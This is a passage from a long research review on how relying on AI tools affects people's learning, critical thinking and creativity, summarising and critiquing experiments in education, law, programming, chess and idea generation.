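They also seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, the odds that a student answered a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%. A change in teaching or in the ability of new students could explain one of these results but is unlikely to explain both.

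This is stronger evidence of lasting harm than any of the 15-minute experiments, but it has weaknesses. The researchers did not know which students had used AI. The 25% fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 44%. The figures also compare successive groups of students and do not follow the same students through years of use.

Newer tools could change these results in either direction. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that write whole programs to leave people with even less practice than the chat assistant in their study did. But a better model might give clearer explanations, which would help people who ask for them. Doctoral students also differ from everyone in these studies because they spend years on one subject, have a supervisor who questions them and have strong reasons to understand their own work. This might protect their learning, but pressure to publish quickly could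 push them towards the fastest way of using AI, which in the Trio experiment was to have it write everything.

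## When does working with AI build skill?

Practising with AI can also leave people better at a task than practising without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 13 randomised experiments in which learners used AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised their scores by 0.18 standard deviations. The results varied widely, from clear gains to losses like the one with the open chatbot in Turkey, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular tool's effect.

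### Better letters with less effort

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people could learn to write better cover letters while doing less of the writing. In one experiment, 2,238 people read a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised improving a bad letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it using those principles. Others practised alone or did not practise. Finally, everyone improved another letter without AI.

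The AI group typed about a quarter as much during practice as people working alone, but produced final letters that scored 0.38 standard deviations higher. The next day, the AI group still scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. People who had practised alone did no better that day than people who had not practised.

Another experiment suggests that the benefit came from seeing a good example. Participants who could read a letter the AI had improved, but not edit it, learned as much as those who practised with the tool, and they spent over two minutes less.

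The scores probably exaggerate the benefit. GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles the tool applied, so people could score well by imitating its style. Human judges, who compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, saw a smaller difference. They favoured letters from the AI group 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who practised alone. In a third experiment, the AI group outscored people who received feedback from professional editors by 0.20 standard deviations, but the judges liked both groups' letters equally.

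Copying answers from a chatbot did not help the Turkish students in the same way. A finished letter shows what good writing looks like, but the answer to a mathematics problem often does not show how to solve it. Lira and colleagues note this limit.

### Making sense of unfamiliar material

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota found that AI strengthened their students' understanding, although they had expected the opposite. The law school's *Research Insights* describes their randomised trial with about 100 students, all past their first year. The students played junior lawyers working on an obscure area of property law. They had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo summarising the legal rule.

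Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this memo. They were told to have it summarise the sources, then to check the summary against the originals and ask about anything unclear. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions from memory and, without AI, wrote a second memo applying the rule to a new case.

Students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better. They did no worse on the questions, and they wrote better second memos. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this last advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI had helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over.

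The same pattern could also appear if the AI group understood the law no better but had better notes. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, students could consult their first memo while writing the second, which gave the AI group that advantage. The multiple-choice questions, which students answered without notes, are a cleaner test of understanding, and the results suggest no harm from AI rather than a benefit.

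Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use AI. A week later, everyone took a test and wrote another essay without AI, the internet or notes, which ruled out better notes as an explanation for any difference. The students who had been allowed AI scored 5.1 percentage points higher on the test, or 0.27 standard deviations, and their essays were clearer and more relevant.

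Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the first session, but the AI group spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner, and they may lose the benefit if they do not use the saved time to read.

In the last part of the Minnesota trial, every student had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI. Weak memos improved, but strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made precise wording vaguer. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because unusually high or low scores tend to move closer to average the next time. No group revised without AI, so we can't tell how much of the change AI caused.

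*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar result from a customer service trial at the online retailer Alibaba, where an AI assistant suggested diagnoses and solutions to service agents. Customers' ratings rose most for the agents who had been rated lowest and fell for those rated highest. Both results concern work done with AI, so they do not show that strong performers lost any skill.

### Gains over months and years

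In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Staff stayed faster during outages of the assistant, which is evidence from ordinary work that working with AI can build skill.

During outages, agents who had used the assistant longer kept a larger advantage, which could reflect job experience. Agents who had followed its suggestions more closely also kept a larger advantage, which experience explains less well. They may have been keener to improve, but they may also have learned from reading good replies to real customers, much as other people learned from reading a good cover letter.

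Chess offers evidence over a longer period. Chess computers became popular in the West after the late 1970s but were unavailable in the Soviet Union, which was short of microchips (INSEAD Knowledge, *Mastering the Game*). *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference in access to estimate the computers' effect, with data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

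Training with a computer raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, according to Yao, with most of the gain among weaker players. Chess uses the Elo system, in which a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. An 11-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.52, barely better than even. Five years of such gains would give a 55-point lead and an expected score of about 0.58.

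A chess computer replaced the opponent, so the player still had to choose every move. But players who trained with one got less practice against typical human mistakes.

Professional Go players also improved after a program stronger than any human became available. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves and found the largest improvement early in the game. They rated the moves by comparing them with the program's, and players can memorise openings, so some of the gain may reflect memory rather than better judgement.

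### Eight years of programming practice

Unlike a chess computer, an AI coding assistant can do the whole exercise. Yao studied what happens over years by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for three signs of it in people's practice:

- They solve more problems on the first attempt.
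- They need fewer attempts for each problem they solve.
- After a failed attempt, they less often try again within 30 minutes.

Someone working alone often submits a program that fails, then fixes and resubmits it. An AI-written program is more likely to pass the first time, and if it fails, a person who did not write it may struggle to fix it quickly. Yao combined the three signs into one score, the practice signature.

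The main comparison covered 5,283 users who had not reached the finals of two elite contests that ban AI. Among them, users whose signature was one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release gained on average about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of about 6% of the average gain. Codeforces ratings resemble chess ratings, and in the Elo formula an 18-point lead gives an expected score of only 0.53. The link was close to zero among people who started competing before 2019 and strongest among those who started after the AI assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021.

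The pattern reversed at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where teams of three compete under supervision without AI. Among finalists who started competing after Copilot appeared, those whose practice had shifted more towards the signature were on teams that did slightly better. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8.

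Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, eliminate people who let AI do their practice for them and leave those who use it to practise better.

Selection effects weaken the evidence for both harm and benefit. People who used AI badly may never have reached the finals, so a positive link among finalists does not mean the same habits would help a typical student. That result also rests on only 67 people. In the open pool, people with a strong signature may have been less determined or chosen easier problems, which would produce both more first-time passes and slower improvement.

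The signature may not reflect AI use. People who had started competing shortly before Copilot appeared practised in much the same way at the same stage of their careers. The difference between the newest and oldest groups was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer. When Yao included less active users, a stronger signature was associated with smaller gains among elite contestants too. The records are consistent with AI helping some learners and holding others back, but they cannot establish that it did either.

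### Which part of the work teaches the skill

The experiments give better evidence, and they suggest that learning depends less on how much work people hand over than on whether they hand over the part they would have learned from. People writing cover letters learned from seeing how the principles applied, which they could do without typing anything. In mathematics, the learning usually comes from finding the method.

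Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 49% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 32% had it do the work. The students who delegated wrote much better essays with AI than the control group, by 0.54 standard deviations, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. The students who worked with the AI gained almost nothing in their first essays but were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the control group a week later, although that could be due to chance. Like the developers learning Trio, whose use of AI fell into six patterns, the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

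Tools that comment on a person's own work leave more of the work to the learner. Yao cites a study in which a system that gave students feedback instead of answers improved their skills more than other kinds of support did. But withholding answers does not guarantee learning. The guided tutor in Turkey did not cause the harm that the open chatbot did, but its users learned no more than students with textbooks.

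Withholding answers can deprive students of useful examples. Khan Academy, an education charity, designed its AI tutor, Khanmigo, not to give direct answers. That makes sense for algebra, but a student learning to write may need to see a good finished paragraph.

A well-designed AI tutor can match a human one. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people prepared for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and those with AI tutors improved about as much on average as those with human tutors.

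What learners already know also matters, but the evidence conflicts on who gains most. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, AI raised test scores by 0.05 standard deviations among students with the lowest grades, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 among the rest. Yet chess computers helped weaker players most, and Lira and colleagues found that people gained about equally whatever their starting skill. One possible reason is that a chess computer or a finished letter works the same way for everyone, while a chatbot's usefulness depends on what people ask it. Schwarcz is wary of letting law students use AI in their first year, before they have the basic skills to use it well.

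### Making people think first

Designers can also ask people to think before the AI helps. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which students had to come up with their own ideas before consulting a chatbot. These students did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI.

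Kewenig and colleagues had 297 workers write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half the workers used a version that asked them to set out their goals and break the task into parts before it produced a draft. These workers wrote better briefs than the others both times, even though the extra questions were gone for the second brief. There was some evidence that they also remembered the topics better three days later.

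Everyone used AI for the second brief, so the experiment does not show that anyone got better at writing without it. It suggests that people learned to direct the AI better, since they gave it clearer goals and divided up the task more carefully. The researchers removed the questions all at once and tested people in the same session. Testing the effect of fading help would require reducing it gradually over weeks and comparing the results with those from constant help.

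The workers who had to think first rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding, even though they did better with it. Enjoyment of learning was 13% higher among the undergraduates who could use ordinary ChatGPT than among those who could not. People who choose their own tools may therefore avoid the ones that teach them most, and companies that want satisfied users have little reason to make their products more demanding. But users' dislike of a tool is not evidence that it teaches them, since a badly designed tool can also be demanding and teach nothing.

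### Testing people without AI

An unaided test gives people a reason to practise even when AI could do the work. In Yao's model, a learner makes the effort if

V × P > κ,

where V is the value of passing, P is the chance of passing after practice and κ is the cost of practising. If a student would give 50 hours of work for a qualification and practice gives a 60% chance of earning it, up to 30 hours of practice is worthwhile.

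The model assumes that people learn nothing from AI without effort, but the cover-letter experiments suggest that this assumption is too strict. If a student has a 40% chance of passing with hardly any practice, practising adds only 20 percentage points and is worth 10 hours. So a test encourages practice only if people are unlikely to pass without practising.

A test might change how people practise, or it might only reveal who has practised. Yao's data cannot show which. If the test only reveals who has practised, it helps employers choose between candidates but does not help anyone learn.

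An approaching test may not be enough to stop students from copying answers. Many of the Turkish students copied them despite facing a graded exam without AI, and did not notice that they had learned less. Frequent tests without AI, with results returned quickly, could show students what they cannot yet do while they still have time to practise differently.

A 2026 committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Yao cites, suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses that assess them mainly without it, through methods such as supervised or oral exams. In an oral exam, the examiner can also ask why a student chose a method, which a polished assignment may not reveal.

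## Does relying on AI weaken abstraction and critical thinking?

Warnings that AI weakens critical thinking or abstraction (seeing what different problems share) often run together three separate claims:

- People think less while they are using AI.
- People understand less of what they produce with it.
- People become less able to think when AI is absent.

Thinking less about a task, understanding the material poorly, and losing the ability to think critically are separate effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A manager who accepts an AI's summary of a report thinks less about the report and may understand it poorly, but may still be able to read the next one as carefully as ever.

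News coverage often blurs the difference between not using a skill and losing it. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports on a survey that asked workers whether they had thought critically while using AI. The survey did not test anyone's skills, so it cannot show that anyone lost them.

### Thinking less while using AI

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they used it. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. One nurse checked a leaflet that ChatGPT had written for diabetes patients against the hospital's guidelines. A salesperson with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the results.

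The more confident people were that AI could do a particular task, the less often they reported thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds that they did, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to judge the AI's answer, reported more critical thinking. Once the analysis accounted for these kinds of confidence, general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

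Checking less may be sensible. Someone who has seen an AI correct grammar well hundreds of times has little reason to inspect every comma. Fifty-five people said they had not thought critically because the task was trivial. Another group of 58 wanted to check the AI's answers but found it difficult, in some cases because they did not know the subject well enough.

Most people also said that thinking took less effort with AI, but Lee and colleagues point out that AI may have made the same thinking easier rather than reduced it. Some of the work also shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving a problem to fitting the AI's solution to the job. Because the survey relied on people's own accounts, it may have missed the most serious lapses, since people can't report accepting a wrong answer if they never noticed it was wrong.

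*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied what people did when an AI was wrong, using seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. In a later experiment, everyone had the assistant for all but one puzzle. Some people also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right.

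| Situation | Puzzles solved, first experiment | Puzzles solved, later experiment | Puzzles solved, later experiment with rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

When people in the first experiment consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because the AI gave wrong answers that people often reach by themselves, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong.

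The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the AI on about 53% of the puzzles it got wrong. If having the AI available made no difference when they didn't consult it, then consulting it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 / 0.53). That is still a large effect for puzzles that take a minute or two.

Having the AI nevertheless helped slightly overall. People solved an average of about 51% of the puzzles with it, compared with 46% alone, although it was wrong about half the time. If people kept using it in the same way, the share of correct answers it would need to give for them to break even, p, is

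71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8,

so p ≈ 0.36. An assistant that was right more than 36% of the time would raise people's scores. Following the AI was therefore a reasonable bet on average, but people were bad at telling which answers to reject.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for people using the AI. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, but were only about 5 points more accurate. In the later experiment, people using the AI were just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

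Rewards and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected the AI's wrong answers from 20% to 42%, so some of the surrender came from lack of effort or from not knowing that the AI made mistakes. The experiment introduced rewards and feedback together, so it cannot separate their effects. Even with both, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the AI was wrong, compared with the 64.2% they solved alone.

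Shaw and Nave interpret their results as evidence for a "System 3", an artificial kind of thinking that operates alongside fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Wharton Executive Education (2026) says System 3 influences today's decisions as much as the other two. But the results can be explained without that theory, because people might defer in the same way to a confident colleague, and none of the experiments included a human adviser for comparison.

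The puzzles are also designed to mislead, and the participants had little at stake. A scientist checking an analysis in their own field knows more about the subject and has more to lose. But the scientist may check less carefully if the AI got the previous 49 analyses that week right.

### Understanding less of the result

People can get a good answer from an AI without understanding it. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictional friend on whether sunscreen containing nanoparticles was safe. The researchers randomly assigned each student either Google or ChatGPT and gave them 20 minutes to research the question. The students then wrote their advice without notes.

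The ChatGPT group found the research less demanding than the Google group did, but gave weaker reasons for their advice. Their reasons averaged 1.20 points out of 7, compared with 1.87 for the Google group, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Both groups scored low, and the study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The groups also saw different information, so the ChatGPT group may have scored lower because the AI's answers contained fewer useful points.

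Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments in which people researched a topic with an AI or a search engine and then wrote advice for a friend. The experiments had 10,462 participants in total, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that even when some experiments gave both groups identical facts, people who had learned from AI summaries showed shallower knowledge. Melumad and Yun attribute this to ready-made summaries sparing people the work of finding and combining sources.

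In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the AI-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

Poor advice can come from lack of effort as well as lack of understanding. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone who had just read a tidy summary may have seen little reason to write much. Testing what people knew and rewarding correct answers would better separate the two explanations.

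Contractor and Reyes gave such a test to the undergraduates who studied blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing, and rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and kept most of that lead a week later. More students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test, which could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain. The questions covered concepts as well as facts, so the gain does not appear to come only from memorising facts.

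The essays are closer to a test of critical thinking. One question asked students to decide whether technology, cost or policy was the main barrier to carbon capture, and to defend the choice with evidence. Markers scored the essays that students wrote without AI a week later:

| Quality of the unaided essay | Advantage of students who had been allowed AI |
|---|---|
| Style and clarity | 0.30 standard deviations |
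| Relevance to the question | 0.26 standard deviations |
| Overall quality | 0.20 standard deviations, could be chance |
| Accuracy, use of evidence, organisation | Positive, but each could be chance |

Contractor and Reyes's results show no sign that AI harmed the students' analysis. Their conclusion that AI improved higher-order learning goes somewhat beyond those results, because a clear and relevant essay can still contain weak analysis, and it is uncertain whether AI improved the students' use of evidence.

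The most likely reason these studies disagree is that AI replaced other sources in some and supplemented them in others. Stadler and colleagues gave students ChatGPT instead of websites. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone an introductory text and let the AI group use the web too. That group spent more of its time reading and searching. Their newer AI model, GPT-4o, may also have helped. A single experiment could test the first explanation by giving one group only AI summaries, another only the original sources, and a third both.

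Using AI does not always inflate people's confidence. People who solved puzzles with AI felt that they knew more, but access to AI did not have that effect on these undergraduates. Those who had been allowed to use AI estimated that it had added 3.8 percentage points to their later test scores, close to the true figure of 5.1. Those who had worked without it thought it would have added 25 points.

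The developers who used AI to learn the Trio library did worse on questions about concepts and debugging. This also fits the idea that people understand less when AI does the part they would have learned from. None of this shows that people lost a general ability to think. A student who learned little about sunscreen could still be just as capable of learning about something else.

### Thinking less well without AI

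To test this claim, a study would need to have AI users work on unfamiliar problems without AI and compare them with people who had not been using it. The two studies people most often cite for the claim fall well short of that.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in sessions spread over four months. One group wrote with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and a third with no tools. In the ChatGPT group, activity in different parts of the brain was less closely coordinated than in the other groups, and after the first session most of the group could not accurately quote from their own essays. These results concern how people think while using AI and how much of the work they take in.

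Only the final session tested people without the AI they were used to, and only 18 of the 54 took part. Nine ChatGPT users wrote without it, and nine unaided writers switched to using it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker coordination than the unaided writers had shown earlier. But the unaided writers had practised over three sessions, while the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study. Comparing two groups of nine also leaves a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations (1.96 × √(2/9)).

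Brain activity is a poor substitute for a test of thinking. Weaker coordination could mean that someone is thinking less well, but also that they are trying less hard or find the task easier. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues called for a more cautious reading of the results, criticising the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported figures.

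The other study is Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people, which Riva and colleagues summarise. People who used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking. Cognitive offloading statistically linked the two, since frequent users offloaded more and people who offloaded more scored lower. The survey measured critical thinking by self-report, and the journal later published a correction to the article.

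This could mean that AI use leads to offloading, which then weakens thinking, but the sequence could also run the other way. Suppose half the people in a survey find analysis difficult, use AI ten times a week and score 50 for critical thinking, while the other half find it easy, use AI twice a week and score 70. Heavy users would score 20 points lower even if AI had never changed anyone's thinking. Offloading would appear to link AI use to lower scores, because people who find analysis difficult have more reason to offload it.

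Differences in age, education or type of work could produce the same pattern. Gerlich measured everything at one time, so no statistical adjustment can establish whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. Following the same people for several years would give better evidence, especially if some of them were randomly given AI.

*The calculator analogy*, however, cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that link language model use to moderate gains in higher-order reasoning. It treats these findings as provisional because the studies are recent and use very different methods. Some of the gains may also be in work done with AI, which wouldn't show that people reason better without it.

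In Shaw and Nave's two later experiments, each person attempted one puzzle without AI, at a random point among the others. Those who had no time limit or rewards solved it 46.9% of the time in one experiment and 42.4% in the other, close to the 45.8% for people who never had AI. So a few minutes with an AI that supplied answers did not obviously make people worse at the next puzzle. This evidence is weak because it compares different samples and some people reached the unaided puzzle before they had used the AI. It also doesn't show the effects of years of use.

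Years of checking less could still do harm. Lee and colleagues warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may get too little practice to do it well. This is Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, applied to office work. It is plausible, but Lee and colleagues' survey did not test it. If people lost only the habit of questioning answers, then rewards and feedback might restore it, as they partly did for the puzzle solvers.

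### Recognising a principle in a new problem

The clearest test of abstraction is whether people can solve a new problem that shares only a principle with the ones they practised, as the tumour problem shares one with the fortress story. None of the AI experiments described here clearly tested this.

Several studies tested tasks closer to the original one. The Minnesota law students applied the same legal rule to a new case, and Contractor and Reyes' undergraduates answered a new question on the same topic. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment in which people who had learned programming with AI scored 0.41 standard deviations higher at modifying code a week later. *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (2025), which Riva and colleagues cite, measured transfer among 117 university students. ChatGPT improved its users' essays, but their knowledge gains and transfer did not differ detectably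 from those of students with other kinds of support. Because the students were split into at least three groups, the margin of error for comparing any two would be about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss or gain.

Evidence for far transfer is weak, so delegating one kind of task is unlikely to harm abstract thinking in general. A loss within a field is easier to imagine. To see that two analyses failed for the same reason, a scientist has to know both well enough to compare them, and someone who has read only the AI's conclusions may not.

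A suitable experiment could use a problem that occurs throughout science, in which the missing cases differ from the ones researchers can see. For example, a survey of graduates' salaries is misleading if mostly the well-paid reply, and so is a study of how long buildings last if it leaves out those that have collapsed. Students would work through several such cases. A week later, without a hint, they would judge a claim about galaxies based on data from a telescope that can detect only the bright ones.

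Researchers would randomly assign the students to one of three groups. The first would find the flaws alone, the second would read an AI's explanations of them, and the third would read the same explanations and then write down what the cases had in common. If the second group did worse than the first but the third did not, the harm would come from failing to compare the cases, and people could avoid it while still using AI. If both AI groups did worse than the first, finding the flaws oneself would matter too. The experiment would need about 400 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the losses in the fractions and Turkish mathematics experiments.

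## Does relying on AI weaken creativity?

Nobody can mark a short story or a research idea as simply right or wrong, so studies of creativity measure several different things. AI can raise some of these measures and lower others.

People who rely on AI may produce less creative work because they have lost some of their ability to come up with ideas, or because they still have that ability but attempt different or less ambitious things. Their ideas may also resemble other people's only because everyone is using similar tools, in which case the resemblance should fade when they stop using them. There is good evidence that ideas become more alike while people are using AI. The evidence that people change what they attempt is weaker, and the experiments that take the AI away do not establish a lasting loss of ability.

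### How researchers measure creativity

Judges usually rate creative work for both originality and usefulness. A chocolate teapot, for example, is original but useless.

Psychologists also use short standard tests of divergent and convergent thinking. Divergent thinking means producing many different ideas. The usual test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as flying trousers as a flag, and researchers count the ideas and score their originality. Convergent thinking means finding the one answer that fits. A typical puzzle asks which word goes with *shelf*, *log* and *worm* (the answer is *book*). These tests are quick and their results are easy to compare, but listing uses for trousers is very different from choosing a research question, so a change in test scores may not carry over to research.

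To measure how alike two ideas are, researchers use a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If A and B are the embeddings of two ideas, then

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

which is 1 when A and B point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A group has varied ideas if the average similarity between them is low, whether or not the ideas are any good.

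### Better ideas that are more alike

Judges rate an idea on its own or against the few others they have read, so its score does not fall when many other people have the same idea. Each person's originality score can therefore rise while the group's ideas become less varied.

Suppose a library asks ten people how to attract more teenagers. Working alone, they make ten different suggestions, each with a 20% chance of success. With AI, each person's suggestion has a 30% chance, but seven people suggest the same games evening, so the library has only four different ideas to try. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

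- without AI: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%
- with AI: 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

The library is worse off even though each person's idea was better. If the AI group had produced seven different ideas instead of four, it would have come out ahead, at 92%. Losing variety does harm only when the loss outweighs the improvement in each idea.

In the best-known early study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

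Writers who could ask AI for five ideas wrote stories that scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. The gains went mainly to writers who had done poorly on a test that asked them to list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

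Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group, and access to five made it 0.72 points more similar. These shifts are small, although the similarity scores of stories written without AI spanned only about 8 points. The writers did not later write a story without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the similarity would have lasted.

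Later studies mostly agree. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies and found that people who used AI produced more similar work. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest on specific problems, such as how to improve public transport. The effect also appeared when studies compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread, though few studies had done this.

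Switching to a different chatbot may not help much. Dolan also describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did at least as well as the average person on most tests, but their answers resembled one another more than people's answers did. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than human ones in all five datasets it examined, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that such studies test particular models at one moment, and that more capable models could give more distinctive answers.

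AI's effect on creativity also depends on people's aims. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jo and Raghavan rewarded writers for originality. These writers copied fewer of the AI's suggestions word for word and produced more varied texts, though still less varied than those of people who wrote without AI.

### When everyone takes the same advice

Answers to factual questions can converge in the same way. Yao summarises a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, in which AI advice made each person more accurate but also made people's answers more alike. People stopped contributing some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. As a result, groups that worked with AI did far worse than groups that worked without it.

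For example, suppose five people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be right about 84% of the time, because the others usually outvote anyone who is wrong. If all five instead follow an AI that is right 75% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 75% of the time. Similarly, when two scientists check an analysis with the same AI, the second check adds less than it appears to.

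Fügener and colleagues measured the answers people gave while they could see the AI's advice. The study is evidence that people set their own knowledge aside, but they may well have used it again once the advice stopped.

### Having ideas after the AI is gone

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested people's ideas after removing the AI. In their first experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for three objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, with two minutes for each. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and some saw seven strategies for finding ideas. After a minute playing a computer game, everyone thought of uses for another object without help.

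In the second experiment, 640 people tried three word puzzles like *shelf, log, worm*. The AI gave some of them the answers and gave others lists of related words as hints. Everyone then tried two more puzzles alone.

| Help from the AI | Unaided test | Result compared with people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made ideas | Unusual uses | No detectable difference in originality |
| Strategies for finding ideas | Unusual uses | Less original, and each person's ideas were more alike |
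| Answers | Word puzzles | No detectable difference |
| Related words as hints | Word puzzles | 10.6 percentage points fewer correct |

Only the people who had received guidance did detectably worse. This is the reverse of the Turkish mathematics experiment, where open access to answers did harm and a tutor that gave hints did not. Kumar and colleagues conclude that AI may hinder independent creativity, but their results support this only for the two kinds of guidance they tested.

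The strategies may have narrowed people's thinking, since someone who has just applied a set of strategies to three objects may apply the same ones to a fourth. But the guidance took longer to read than an answer, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the people who read it may have been tired. The gap on the word puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 18.6 points. That range is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat each person's two answers as independent.

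People who saw ready-made ideas may have lost nothing because they mostly kept thinking for themselves. The AI's ideas scored almost half a point higher on a five-point scale than the ideas these people submitted, so they often left better ideas unused. That cannot explain the word puzzles, where people used the answers and still showed no detectable loss. A few minutes of missed practice may be too little to matter.

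A longer experiment also found no loss of ability. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 students two creative tasks a day for a week. On days two to six, about half used ChatGPT and did much better than the others. On day seven, everyone worked without it and most of that advantage disappeared, but the former ChatGPT users did not fall behind. They scored 17.6 for novelty on the unusual-uses test, compared with 13.0 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT restricts creative capability in the long run.

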